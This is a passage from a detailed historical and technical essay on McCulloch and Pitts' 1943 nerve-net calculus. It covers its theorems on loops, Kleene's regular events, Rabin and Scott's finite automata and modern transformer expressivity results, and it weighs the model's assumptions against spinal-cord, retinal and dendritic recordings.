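| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A fires at every step divisible by 3, B one step later and C two steps later. An "and" neuron with inputs from A and x therefore responds to x only at every third step. If that neuron excites a self-exciting neuron like M, the net records whether x has ever fired at a step divisible by 3.

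The ring's state records only the remainder when the number of steps passed is divided by 3, so it is the same at step 6 as at step 0. A longer ring has a longer period. At half a millisecond per synapse, a ring would need about 400 to 670 neurons to repeat at the rate of the tremor that McCulloch had seen at Bellevue.

A ring of three neurons, each either firing or silent, has eight possible states. If all three neurons stay silent or all three fire at every step, the state never changes, so the ring cannot track time. With one impulse the ring cycles through three states, and with two impulses it cycles through the remaining three.

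### Theorems VIII to X

For nets with loops, McCulloch and Pitts returned to their two central problems.

Theorem VIII is about calculating what a given net does. Its proof starts from a smallest set of neurons whose removal would leave no loops. In the ring, any one of the three neurons is such a set. McCulloch and Pitts called the size of this set, p, the "order" of the net and regarded it as an index of how complicated the net's behaviour can be. Once the activity of these p neurons is known, the activity of all the others can be calculated with the methods for loop-free nets.

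The p neurons have 2ᵖ combinations of firing and silence. The theorem is that combination i is present at time t if and only if there is a list of combinations that begins with the one actually present at the start, ends with i at time t, and changes only in ways that the connections and the inputs produce. Successive entries in the list can be several steps apart, which is meant to allow for loops of different lengths. For the neuron M in the first table, the list is "silent, silent, silent, firing, firing" and so on. A computer scientist today would call such a list the run of a finite automaton.

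Theorem IX concerns which descriptions a net with loops can satisfy. A description obviously cannot require a net to respond to inputs that have not yet arrived. The full condition, which is supposed to be both necessary and sufficient, involves classes of functions that McCulloch and Pitts called "prehensible". They described it as fairly simple in principle but not in detail, and admitted that applying it would mean searching an enormous number of classes.

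They therefore added Theorem X, a sufficient condition that is much easier to use. It starts with the temporal propositional expressions of loop-free nets and allows three additions:

- P has been true at every step so far.
- P has been true at some step so far.
- The number of the present step leaves the remainder m when divided by n.

A net exists for any combination of these. The proof mainly uses the circuits described above, with self-exciting neurons for "every" and "some" and a ring of n neurons for the remainder.

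Piccinini notes that every commentator since Fitch in 1944 has remarked on the obscurity of this part of the paper, and calls it "almost impenetrable" and partly mistaken. Kay describes the whole paper as a classic "often cited but seldom read". The computer scientist Manuel Blum was kinder in his 1977 *Notes on McCulloch-Pitts A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, conceding only that the notation was "perhaps, not the best" and reporting that the journal's referee had found not a single word wasted.

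The proof may be hard to follow because it is too brief. McCulloch and Pitts wrote that lack of space had made them present the argument "very sketchily", and they promised a fuller version. Partway through, the subscripts that label neurons also become variables, so the reader has to keep track of whether a number stands for a neuron, a combination of neurons or a moment in time.

### Kleene's apparent counterexample

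Kleene tried to follow the argument but gave up because of a formula that McCulloch and Pitts offered as a "less exact" version of the one in Theorem VIII. As Kleene understood it, the formula implied that the starting state can affect whether a neuron fires only through the firing of one suitably chosen neuron.

He then described a net in which neuron P fires if and only if the input N has fired at every step so far and two other neurons, M₁ and M₂, were both firing at the start. One way to build it is to give P, M₁ and M₂ each a threshold of 3 and one synapse from each of N, M₁ and M₂. If either M₁ or M₂ is silent at the start, no neuron but N fires after that. Knowing only that one of them was firing at the start is therefore not enough to predict whether P will fire.

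Kleene called this an "apparent counterexample" and wrote that it had discouraged him from trying further to decipher Part III. His caution was sensible, because the fault seems to lie in the simplified formula rather than the idea behind it. In the exact version, the numbers on the list stand for combinations of neurons, so "M₁ and M₂ both firing" can be a single entry. The simplified version uses the same numbers but attaches the starting one to the symbol for a single neuron. Replacing that symbol with the one for a combination removes this objection, though the proof may have other faults.

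### States and regular events

Kleene worked out his own theory of loops, partly because chains of delay neurons are impractical for lifelong memory. For something that happened at the age of ten to influence behaviour at sixty, an impulse would have to travel along a chain for fifty years. He estimated that the chain would need 1.5 trillion neurons, although at his half a millisecond per step it would need about 3 trillion, dozens of times the number in a human brain. The behaviour would also need different connections for every possible delay. In Kleene's example, Solomon Grundy burns his hand on Monday, and one net keeps him from touching the stove on Tuesday and a partly different one on Wednesday. If he outlives his delay chains, each further day he lives makes him forget another day from the start of his life.

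We can analyze a net with loops by what it retains rather than by how long ago an input arrived. A net with n neurons besides its inputs has at most 2ⁿ states, since each neuron is either firing or silent. The next state depends only on the present state and the present input. If two histories lead to the same state, the net will respond identically to any later inputs, so the difference between those histories is permanently lost.

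A machine of this kind is a finite automaton. Kleene defined finite automata more broadly than nets, allowing each cell any finite number of internal states instead of two, and showed that they can recognise nothing that nets cannot.

Kleene also proved that nets with loops can recognise all "regular events" and no others, provided that the designer may choose which neurons are firing at the start. A regular event is an input pattern built from single-step patterns by applying three operations a finite number of times: either E or F, E followed by F, and E repeated any number of times and then followed by F. Kleene invited readers to suggest a more descriptive word than "regular", but the name stuck.

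An example is the event "x has fired an odd number of times". With 1 for an impulse and 0 for silence, the input consists of any number of 0s and a 1, then any number of blocks that each contain exactly two 1s, and finally any number of 0s. No loop-free net can recognise it, because an impulse in the distant past matters as much as one that has just arrived. Three neurons with loops are enough:

- A has h = 1. It receives an excitatory synapse from x and inhibitory synapses from A and B. It fires when the count has just changed from even to odd.
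- B has h = 1. It receives excitatory synapses from A and B and an inhibitory one from x. It fires when the count was already odd and x has been silent.
- C has h = 1 and fires if A or B has fired.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

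C fires at a given step if x had fired an odd number of times by two steps earlier. It is silent at step 5 because x had fired twice by step 3, and it fires again at step 6 because x fired for the third time at step 4.

Theorem X does not cover this event, even though the net is tiny. Circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates with a fixed number of layers can check any condition built by the theorem's rules, without the number of gates growing too fast as the input gets longer. In the 1980s complexity theorists proved that circuits within these limits cannot tell odd counts from even ones. The theorem's condition omits one of the simplest things a loop can do, although McCulloch and Pitts thought it "probably covers most practical purposes".

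A simple construction turns any finite automaton into a net. Each input symbol has its own line, with exactly one line active at every step, and each pair of a state and a symbol has one neuron with threshold h = 2. The neuron for state q and symbol a receives one synapse from line a and one from every neuron whose pair leads to state q. Only one pair neuron fires at a time, so this one fires exactly when the automaton was in state q and received a. A start neuron fires once to replace the missing predecessor at the first step, and an "or" neuron fires after any pair neuron that leads to a "yes". An automaton with ten states and three symbols therefore needs 30 pair neurons plus these two. As with von Neumann's pairs of lines, the net needs no inhibition.

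### Rabin and Scott

By the late 1950s, the automaton had become more important than the neurons. The logicians Michael Rabin and Dana Scott did most of their work on the subject at IBM in the summer of 1957 and published it in 1959 as *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*. They cited the nerve nets of McCulloch and Pitts as one of the first of many equivalent definitions and named Kleene as a particular influence. They defined an automaton without neurons or wiring, as a finite set of states, a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol, a starting state, and a set of states that count as "yes". It reads a tape of symbols once from left to right and accepts the tape if it finishes in a "yes" state.

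Michael Rabin and Dana Scott preferred the finite automaton to Turing's machine as a model of real computers. A physical machine has a fixed amount of memory, but a Turing machine may need any amount of tape, and even for simple calculations no limit can be set in advance.

Finite memory makes some tasks impossible. Rabin and Scott proved that no finite automaton accepts exactly the tapes that have some number of 0s, then a single 1, and then the same number of 0s again. A net of three neurons, for example, has at most eight states, so at least two of the nine runs of zero to eight 0s must leave it in the same state. Suppose these are the runs of length 2 and 7. If a 1 and two more 0s follow, the net must either accept both 00100 and 0000000100 or reject both, but only 00100 has the pattern.

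A larger net can handle longer runs of zeros, but for any fixed net, some runs are still too long. To handle every run of up to 1,000 zeros, a net has to distinguish 1,001 lengths, which takes at least ten neurons, since nine have only 512 states.

The same reasoning gives the smallest automaton for a regular pattern. Two input histories can share a state if no continuation would make the right answers differ, and Rabin and Scott credited Anil Nerode with observing that the number of groups formed this way is the smallest possible number of states. For the odd count there are two groups, odd and even. One neuron has two states, but it cannot track the odd count because its next state would have to be the exclusive-or of x and its present state, which no single McCulloch-Pitts neuron can compute. The number of states therefore gives a lower limit on the number of neurons, but the firing rule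 may prevent a net from reaching that limit.

Rabin and Scott also tried to make the automaton more powerful. They let it choose between several moves, accepting a tape if some series of choices leads to "yes", and they let it move back and forth along the tape. Neither change lets it recognise a new pattern, though a machine with choices can need far fewer states. For ordinary automata, they gave methods for deciding whether a machine accepts any tape and whether two machines accept the same tapes. Both methods therefore also apply to nets. When an automaton can move in both directions on two tapes, no general method can decide even whether it accepts any input.

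### The remark about Turing machines

Many writers credit McCulloch and Pitts with a proof that their nets can compute whatever a Turing machine can. The paper contains no such proof, and its authors asserted something different. After Theorem X, McCulloch and Pitts made three claims about Turing's machine, which they described as "easily shown":

- A net that has a tape, scanners to read it and the means to act on it can compute only numbers that a Turing machine can compute.
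- Such a net can compute all of those numbers.
- A net with loops but no tape can compute some of them, "but no others, and not all of them".

All three are correct on a natural reading. A Turing machine is a finite automaton that can read, write and move back and forth on an unlimited tape. There is a net for every finite automaton, so a net can replace the automaton while the tape provides the storage. But this argument depends on a result that Kleene proved eight years later, and Piccinini points out that McCulloch and Pitts did not define what it means for a net to compute a number.

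The limit on nets without a tape follows from their finite number of states. Turing's computable numbers are those whose digits a machine can print one after another without end. Suppose that a net with n neurons and no input produces binary digits through one of its neurons, which gives 1 when it fires and 0 when it is silent. After at most 2ⁿ steps the net must return to a state it has been in before, and from then on the digits repeat. Neuron C in the ring produces 0.001001001…, which is 1/7. A larger net can produce other fractions, but the digits of √2 never settle into a repeating cycle, so no net can produce them all, although a Turing machine can. Kleene reached a similar conclusion for nets that receive input. He gave an example of an event that follows a simple computable rule but that no net can represent.

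McCulloch and Pitts thought the connection gave Turing's definition of computability "a psychological justification", because anything an organism can compute would be computable in Turing's sense. This assumes, without evidence, that brains have the same limits as McCulloch-Pitts nets. They also listed "Kleene's primitive recursiveness" among the equivalents of Turing's definition. The equivalent notion is general recursiveness, and the primitive recursive functions are only some of the functions a Turing machine can compute.

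The exaggerated version of the claim goes back to McCulloch. In a letter of October 1948, which Piccinini quotes, he wrote that the 1943 paper "shows that such nets can compute any computable number", leaving out the tape. In a discussion printed in 1951, he said that he and Pitts had been "treating the brain as a Turing machine", and that the simplest assumptions were enough to show that a nervous system can compute any computable number. Readers who found Part III impenetrable could understandably have relied on his account of it.

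Piccinini's example of the later error is a 2000 article by Christof Koch and Idan Segev. According to them, McCulloch and Pitts proved that enough of these units, suitably connected, are capable of universal computation and can perform any computation that a digital computer can. Universal computation needs unlimited storage, which no single net has. But a digital computer with a fixed amount of memory is a finite automaton, so some net can do whatever it does. The 1943 paper proved neither claim.

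The blog post *The Computational Theory of Cognition* sums up the relation by calling the nets "Turing machines without tapes". But it also says that McCulloch and Pitts argued, "roughly", that neural networks are Turing machines, so even someone who knows the correction can fall back on the old summary.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

Researchers have moved on from the 1943 neuron but still ask which patterns a network can recognise, and the answer now depends a good deal on how precisely the network stores its numbers. A recurrent network is a net with loops whose units take numerical values. It reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds its activity back into itself. If it has d units and each value occupies b bits, it has at most 2ᵇᵈ states. For fixed b and d, it is therefore a finite automaton and can recognise only regular patterns, whatever its weights.

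Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1995) that, without a limit on precision, a recurrent network with a fixed number of units and rational weights can simulate any Turing machine. The digits of a unit's value hold the symbols on the tape, so the value needs more digits as the tape gets longer.

A transformer, the network used in most large language models, has no loop within a single pass over its input. It processes all positions of a text in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. Theorists compare it to a threshold circuit, a loop-free arrangement of gates that each respond when at least a certain number of their inputs are active. A threshold circuit with negation added is close to a loop-free net of McCulloch-Pitts neurons that receives its whole input at once. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve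 with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class defined by threshold circuits, if its depth is fixed and the number of bits in its values grows as the logarithm of the input length. Threshold circuits can count, so TC⁰ includes both the odd count and the pattern of equal runs of 0s that no finite automaton can recognize. But if TC⁰ is smaller than the related class NC¹, it leaves out some regular patterns. One consists of the sequences of rearrangements that return five cups to their original order. A finite automaton needs only 120 states to recognize this pattern, one for each order of the cups.

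In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with logarithmic precision can recognise every regular pattern if the number of layers also grows as the logarithm of the input length. The transformer combines the effects of neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, so about ten rounds are enough for 1,000 symbols. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), they kept the depth fixed and added blank symbols to the input as extra working space. With logarithmic precision, an idealised form of attention and enough blanks, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in a version of TC⁰ whose circuits follow a simple common plan.

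Fixed precision is much more restrictive. Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell, in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), studied transformers of fixed depth in which each position receives information only from earlier ones and has no label for its place in the sequence. These transformers can recognise exactly the patterns that can be described in a logic whose only way of referring to time is "at some earlier position". The self-exciting neuron M represents the same statement. The logic has no equivalent of the ring that keeps time, or even of the one-step delay in the loop-free nets, so it describes less than Theorem X does, and it too leaves out the odd count.

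## Recordings from real neurons: how the assumptions have fared

The theorems of the 1943 paper would hold even if no living cell satisfied its five assumptions. Only experiments can show whether real neurons satisfy them, and at the time the experiments were indirect. Nobody had yet recorded from inside a neuron in a mammal's brain or spinal cord, so physiologists inferred what single cells did from the activity of whole nerves and muscles. They had good evidence from nerve fibres that the impulse is all-or-none. Their knowledge of synapses came largely from studies of the spinal cord, including some of the newest results, by David Lloyd.

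### Lloyd's measurements in the spinal cord

Lloyd took his doctorate in Charles Sherrington's laboratory at Oxford and moved to the Rockefeller Institute in New York in 1939. According to Patton's *David P. C. Lloyd* (1994), an engineer there built amplifiers and oscilloscopes that hardly any other laboratory had.

Sensory fibres enter the spinal cord through its dorsal roots. The fibres of motor neurons, which make muscles contract, leave through its ventral roots. Lloyd's colleague Birdsey Renshaw stimulated a dorsal root, recorded what came out of the ventral root, and put the delay at one synapse at 0.5 to 0.9 milliseconds. The earliest impulses emerged too soon for two such delays, so they must have crossed only one synapse. (Patton dates the measurement to 1946, which must be too late, since Lloyd was building on it by 1943.)

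Lloyd used this one-synapse reflex as a measuring instrument, because the size of the volley leaving the ventral root indicates how many motor neurons have fired. He gave a test stimulus alone, then gave it again just after stimulating a different nerve. A larger volley the second time meant that stimulating the other nerve had brought more motor neurons to threshold, and a smaller one meant that it had inhibited some of them.

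He found that the thickest sensory fibres from a muscle fire that muscle's own motor neurons. They also make the motor neurons of muscles that work with it easier to fire, though they do not normally fire those cells by themselves. This fits the second assumption well, since excitation too weak to fire a cell can still add to a sum. The same fibres inhibit the motor neurons of opposing muscles.

Herbert Gasser, the director of the institute, had suggested that inhibition might only be a temporary loss of responsiveness in intermediate neurons that had just fired. On Renshaw's figures, a path through an intermediate neuron crosses two synapses and should take at least 1 millisecond. McCulloch and Pitts wrote that some inhibition took less than that, and that this "excludes internuncials", the physiologists' word for intermediate neurons.

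According to *Pioneers in CNS inhibition*, by Callister, Schaefer and colleagues, Renshaw reported in 1942 that this inhibition took about 1 millisecond, just long enough for two of the fastest synapses. Renshaw had made some of the measurements, and he thought it wise to be "noncommittal" about whether the sensory fibres acted directly, but McCulloch and Pitts were more confident a year later.

Lloyd's method also could not show whether inhibition was absolute. A smaller volley means that fewer cells fired. That would happen if inhibition blocked some cells completely and missed the others, or if it raised every cell's threshold and only the most strongly excited cells still reached it.

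Older evidence already favoured the second possibility over the absolute rule. In 1932 John Eccles, an Australian physiologist in Sherrington's group, summarised several years of experiments on cat reflexes and concluded that inhibition of a motor neuron varies in strength, that successive inhibitory volleys add up, and that a strongly excited cell is harder to inhibit. Much of his evidence came from measuring the force of whole muscles, so McCulloch and Pitts could fairly say that experiments had not settled the question for a single synapse.

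Lloyd published the time course of both effects in 1946, three years after the McCulloch-Pitts paper. Facilitation was greatest when the two volleys arrived together and then decayed exponentially with a time constant of 4 milliseconds. Inhibition was greatest when the inhibiting volley arrived half a millisecond before the other, and decayed at the same rate.

These figures do not fit the 1943 neuron, which can add up impulses only if they arrive within a quarter of a millisecond of each other. On Lloyd's curve, about 94 per cent of the facilitation remains after a quarter of a millisecond, 78 per cent after one millisecond and 37 per cent after four. If each time step lasted half a millisecond, excitation and inhibition would both persist for at least eight steps after the one in which they arrived. McCulloch and Pitts attributed such long summation to paths of different lengths in the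 net. Lloyd's curves alone could not rule out this explanation, because a volley may also reach the motor neurons by slower routes. Recordings from inside the cells soon ruled it out.

### Inside a motor neuron

In mid-1951, two groups began recording from inside motor neurons in the cat's spinal cord. Lawrence Brock, John Coombs and Eccles worked in Dunedin, New Zealand, and Walter Woodbury and Harry Patton in Seattle.

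Eccles described the technique in his Nobel lecture, *The ionic mechanism of postsynaptic inhibition* (1963). The experimenter pushes a glass pipette, filled with salt solution and about half a thousandth of a millimetre wide at the tip, into the spinal cord and searches blindly for a cell. If the membrane seals around the glass, the cell may behave normally for hours. The lecture gives the following values, some from later work in Canberra.

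| Measurement in a cat's motor neuron | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Voltage inside the resting cell | −70 mV |
| Rise in voltage at which the cell fires | 18 mV, to −52 mV |
| Voltage towards which excitatory synapses drive the cell | 0 mV |
| Voltage towards which inhibitory synapses drive the cell | −80 mV |

A volley in excitatory fibres raised the cell's voltage quickly, and it then fell back more slowly. The more synapses were active, the higher the voltage rose, and at 18 millivolts the cell fired an impulse. Stronger stimulation made the impulse start earlier. Threshold, summation and the all-or-none impulse therefore appeared in a single cell, as the first two assumptions require. Because the voltage decayed slowly, one cell could also add up impulses that arrived at different times, without any delay paths in the net.

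For about fifteen years Eccles had argued that synapses work electrically. On his theory, an inhibitory volley should have raised the recorded voltage, whereas it should have lowered the voltage if the fibres released a chemical. The voltage fell, by an amount that depended on the strength of the stimulus, and he gave up the electrical theory. The result also counted against McCulloch and Pitts, who had preferred an electrical explanation.

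The graded size of this potential counts against a universal veto. Suppose each excitatory synapse raises the voltage by 1 millivolt and 18 of them are enough to fire a resting cell. If inhibition has just lowered the voltage by 3 millivolts, the threshold rises from 18 synapses to 21, which is relative inhibition. Eccles reported that the effects of separate inhibitory synapses add up in the same way as those of excitatory ones, so a single active inhibitory synapse makes only a small difference. Under the fourth assumption, one would be enough to silence the cell and a second would add nothing.

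The effect of a synapse can also change direction. When Eccles's group injected enough chloride into a motor neuron to more than triple its concentration, the inhibitory potential reversed and the same synapses raised the voltage. Injecting sulphate did nothing. The inhibitory chemical opens channels that let small ions such as chloride through, and the direction they flow depends on what is already in the cell.

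### The missing relay

In the Dunedin recordings of Lloyd's direct inhibition, the inhibitory potential began just over 1 millisecond later than the excitatory one. Eccles, who then accepted Lloyd's view, attributed the delay to slow conduction in the last branches of the sensory fibres. In 1953 his colleague Paul Fatt pointed out that the delay would also fit an extra synapse in the pathway. Eccles, Fatt and Sven Landgren then found that slow conduction was not the cause, and located cells in the cord that could relay the signal. Swedish researchers later found that most of the relay cells lie elsewhere in the cord, but confirmed that the relay exists.

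Lloyd never accepted this. He had seen inhibition when the two volleys were less than half a millisecond apart, which seemed to leave no time for a relay. Eccles replied that the motor neurons in a reflex do not all fire at once, so inhibition that comes too late for the first cells can still stop the later ones. Lloyd and Wilson (1959), in *Functional Organization in the Terminal Segments of the Spinal Cord*, studied reflexes in the lowest part of the cord and again concluded that the sensory fibres inhibit motor neurons directly. They also denied that the inhibitory potential was the main cause of the inhibition. Most physiologists sided with Eccles.

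McCulloch and Pitts had therefore reached a correct conclusion from a mistaken premise. Some synapses inhibit the receiving neuron directly, as their fourth assumption requires, but in this pathway the relay cell makes them, not the sensory fibre.

From this case and a few others, Eccles concluded that the mammalian nervous system has separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and that an inhibitory neuron inhibits at all its synapses. Until then, physiologists had generally believed that one neuron could do both. McCulloch and Pitts seem to have believed this too, since in their net for the heat illusion the cold receptor excites two cells and inhibits a third. Under Eccles's rule, the receptor would need an inhibitory relay neuron to inhibit the third cell. The relay would add a time step, so the other signals would arrive too early unless they also passed through a delay neuron.

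Following the rule does not always require a larger net. The exclusive-or net built from "x₁ and not x₂" and "x₂ and not x₁" breaks the rule, because each input excites one cell and inhibits another. The version built from "x₁ or x₂" and "not both" also has three neurons but obeys the rule, because its inputs only excite and the cell that detects "both" only inhibits.

The Renshaw cell, an inhibitory cell, forms a loop with motor neurons much like those in the proof of Theorem V, where a neuron's own firing makes it harder to fire again. The fibre of a motor neuron sends a branch back into the spinal cord, where it excites a Renshaw cell, which inhibits motor neurons. However, the Renshaw cell responds to one volley with a burst of impulses, at rates above 1,000 a second, while a McCulloch-Pitts neuron outside a loop would fire once.

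### Spontaneous firing and changing synapses

Piccinini notes that neurons also fire without any stimulus. This removes the restriction on "not" in Theorem III, because that restriction depends on a silent net staying silent. If a cell fires steadily by itself and an input inhibits it, the cell is active when the input is silent, so the net can compute "not" without a constantly active input from outside.

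Synapses also change, as McCulloch and Pitts knew. Lloyd came across one example when he turned the wrong dial on his stimulator and gave a nerve a short high-frequency burst. He corrected the setting to one stimulus per second and, in Patton's account, watched the reflexes grow until they no longer fitted on the screen. They stayed unusually large for several minutes. Lloyd attributed this to a change in the endings of the sensory fibres. The theorem on extinction covers only changes in the receiving cell, so a net would need further loops to imitate the effect. Lloyd published the finding in 1949. It did not yet amount to learning, since the reflexes returned to normal.

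### A local veto

The best support for absolute inhibition comes from shunting inhibition, in which a synapse may produce no visible potential. An inhibitory synapse opens channels in the membrane, and ions flow through them until the voltage reaches a particular value. If that value is close to the cell's resting voltage, opening the channels barely changes the voltage of a resting cell. But it makes the membrane leakier, so more of the current from any excitation escapes.

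At a single point on the cell, its effect is roughly to divide the excitation. Let *e* be the strength of the excitation and *s* the size of the shunt, both as multiples of the membrane's normal leak. Excitatory synapses drive the voltage towards a value 70 millivolts above rest, so the steady rise in voltage is

**70*e* / (1 + *e* + *s*)**

With *e* = 0.4 and no shunt, the voltage rises by 20 millivolts, so a cell with a threshold of 18 millivolts fires. A shunt of *s* = 1 cuts the rise to about 12 millivolts, and the cell does not fire. Doubling the excitation to 0.8 brings the rise back to 20 millivolts. Stronger excitation can overcome the shunt, so the shunt is still not a veto.

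The outcome changes when the excitatory synapse is on a dendrite, one of the branches that carry most of a neuron's synapses. The current then has to travel along the branch to reach the cell body. In a toy example, the branch has an outer and an inner half, each with a conductance equal to the leak conductance of the cell body's membrane. The example ignores all other leaks and adds a shunt of the same conductance.

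| Position of the shunt | Excitation needed to raise the cell body by 18 mV |
|---|---|
| No shunt | 1.125 |
| At the excitatory synapse | 4.5 |
| Halfway between the synapse and the cell body | No amount is enough |

Excitation can raise the voltage at the synapse by at most 70 millivolts. Without a shunt, that maximum raises the voltage at the cell body by 23 millivolts. With a shunt halfway along the branch, the rise at the cell body is only 14 millivolts, so the cell does not fire however many excitatory synapses are active at the outer end.

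In *Nonlinear Interactions in a Dendritic Tree* (1983), Christof Koch, Tomaso Poggio and Vincent Torre modelled the effect in realistic dendrites of a ganglion cell, one of the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. Shunting inhibition worked best on the direct path between the excitation and the cell body, and much less well farther out on the branch. For brief signals, the timing of the excitation and inhibition also had to match closely. They proposed that a dendrite could carry out "and not" operations in this way.

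Such a veto blocks only the excitation that has to pass it, so input on other branches can still fire the cell. A shunt at the cell body comes closer to the 1943 rule because current from every dendrite passes through there. Some inhibitory synapses are located there, including those that basket cells make on neurons in the hippocampus.

Local vetoes also make a neuron more powerful than the 1943 rule allows. Suppose that input *a* excites one branch and *y* can veto it, while *b* excites another branch and *z* can veto that. The cell fires for

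(a and not y) or (b and not z)

No linear threshold unit can do this. It would have to fire for *a* with *z* and for *b* with *y*, so the four weights would have to total at least twice the threshold. But it would also have to stay silent for *a* with *y* and for *b* with *z*, so the same four weights would have to total less than twice the threshold. The same computation takes three McCulloch-Pitts neurons. If *b* also controls the veto on the first branch and *a* the veto on the second, the formula becomes exclusive-or.

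### Inhibition before the synapse

McCulloch and Pitts later helped find a kind of inhibition that their model leaves out. In *Reflex Inhibition by Dorsal Root Interaction*, they and colleagues including Howland and Lettvin looked for the place where one sensory volley weakens the effect of another.

They stimulated one dorsal root of an anaesthetised cat and, 20 milliseconds later, the next one up. They inserted ten fine electrodes into the cord in steps of 0.15 millimetres and made nine records at each stop. The voltage at one point can come from activity far away, so the voltages alone would not have shown where the impulses were. The group therefore compared the voltage at each point of a grid with the average of its four neighbours, which indicates whether current is entering or leaving the cells at that point. The calculation used nearly 1,500 records from 162 positions.

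The second volley was already much weaker in the white matter, the outer part of the cord where the long fibres run. It had hardly begun to reach the grey matter, where the synapses on motor neurons are. Something had blocked impulses inside the sensory fibres, but the experiment did not show what. Howland and colleagues admitted that heavy anaesthesia had made the conditions very unnatural. They had also seen the inhibition without anaesthesia, but barbiturates made it stronger and longer-lasting.

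In 1943 McCulloch and Pitts wrote that an impulse spreads to all parts of the neuron. If other activity can stop the impulse on the way, a neuron may fire but fail to signal some of its target cells. This kind of inhibition also blocks one input without affecting the others. If a cell fires for *a* or *b*, and an inhibitory input *y* acts only on the fibre from *a*, the cell fires for "(*a* and not *y*) or *b*". A single McCulloch-Pitts neuron cannot do this, because *y* would stop the whole cell from firing, even when *b* is active.

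### The frog's eye

McCulloch and Pitts described their best-known experiment in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), written with Jerome Lettvin and the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana. The four recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve, both in the nerve and where the fibres end in the brain. Earlier experimenters had mostly used spots of light. This group put the frog in front of a grey hemisphere and used magnets to move objects across its inner surface, so the frog saw something more like its ordinary surroundings.

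The fibres fell into four main classes:

- Some responded to a sharp edge in their part of the visual field and kept responding if it stayed there.
- Some responded to a small dark object with a curved edge, especially one that moved in jerks.
- Some responded to any moving edge.
- Some responded when the light dimmed.

The second class attracted the most attention. These fibres fired for a dark object the size of a fly but ignored a moving picture of grass and flowers, and changes in general lighting had little effect on their response. The paper suggested that they were well suited to detecting insects. The four classes end at different depths in the brain, and each forms its own map of what the eye sees.

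The result in the frog fits McCulloch's idea of impulses as abstract propositions, since an impulse in a fibre of the second class comes close to the statement "there is a small dark thing moving here". It fits the rest of the theory less well, because the input neurons in the 1943 nets deliver simple facts and the logic takes place afterwards, whereas in the frog much of the work was complete before any signal left the eye. Physiologists also learned that most cells in the retina signal with graded voltages rather than impulses, so an all-or-none calculus does not describe how the eye reaches its results.

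Lettvin later recalled that the experiment disappointed Pitts, who concluded that logic was less central to the brain than he had expected. This is one friend's memory of a difficult period in Pitts's life. The experiment does show that McCulloch and Pitts could do important work on the nervous system without their logical calculus, but it doesn't prove that the frog's brain makes no use of logic.

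### One sum or many

The firing rule treats a neuron as a single place where excitation adds up. Shunting inhibition already makes this doubtful, and some dendrites produce impulses of their own as well as leaking current.

Albert Gidon and colleagues studied human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. In *Dendritic Action Potentials and Computation in Human Layer 2/3 Cortical Neurons* (2020), they reported dendritic impulses that were largest when the stimulus was just strong enough to start them and smaller when it was stronger. The proof that no single McCulloch-Pitts neuron can compute exclusive-or depends on the principle that more excitation never makes a neuron less likely to fire, and these dendrites violate that principle. If either of two inputs alone produces a large impulse and both together produce a small one, the dendrite responds strongly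 only when exactly one input is active, which is exclusive-or. The team measured the impulses in real cells but demonstrated exclusive-or in a computer model based on those measurements, not in a living person's neuron.

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a large rat cortical cell, millisecond by millisecond, from its inputs. A good match needed five to eight layers. When they removed NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. These excitatory receptors pass more current once the local voltage has risen, so neighbouring synapses strengthen each other's effects. The result comes from a simulation rather than a real cell, and the number of layers depends on the type of network and how close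 a match is required. That number is a measure of complexity, but it does not prove that fewer layers could never be enough.

More recent work suggests that parts of one neuron also learn by different rules. In *Distinct Synaptic Plasticity Rules Operate Across Dendritic Compartments in Vivo During Learning* (2025), William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama followed single synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement. Synapses on the upper dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active together with their neighbours, while those on the lower dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active when the cell fired. Preventing the cells from firing reduced the strengthening on the lower dendrites but not on the upper ones.

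McCulloch and Pitts could answer much of this by replacing the complicated neuron with a net, as they did for relative inhibition. A dendrite with a local veto is equivalent to an "and not" neuron, apart from timing, and a cell with several such dendrites is equivalent to a small net. The mathematics still holds, but one unit of the theory no longer corresponds to one cell. McCulloch had wanted that correspondence, and he and Pitts wrote that the smallest mental event "can be no less than the activity of a single neuron".

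### Why physiologists ignored the theory

Neurophysiologists made little use of the 1943 paper, and Lettvin was still complaining about this in 1989. He wrote that when a field has no theory, one would expect a new one to stimulate the imagination, but neurobiology "ignored the structure, the message, and the form" of this one, and the people it inspired went into artificial intelligence instead. Piccinini suggests that physiologists may have made little use of the theory because it made no testable predictions, did not explain anything they had observed, and was far from what they could do in a laboratory.

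Lettvin's complaint rests on a false premise, because Rashevsky's group had been publishing theories of neural networks for years. He also weakened it by writing elsewhere that the logical calculus was "not even a caricature of any existing nervous process", so physiologists could hardly be blamed for not using it to study such processes. Nor were they hostile to the idea of circuits. According to Callister and colleagues, Eccles compared the nervous system in 1953 to a telephone system, with nerve fibres as the lines and synapses as the exchanges.

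Piccinini's explanation is stronger, with the qualification that any particular net yields exact predictions. The net for the heat illusion, for example, implies a moment of warmth after a long cold stimulus ends. But nobody knew how such a net was wired in a real animal, and the theory allows an unlimited number of nets with the same behaviour, so if one prediction failed, a theorist could choose another net.

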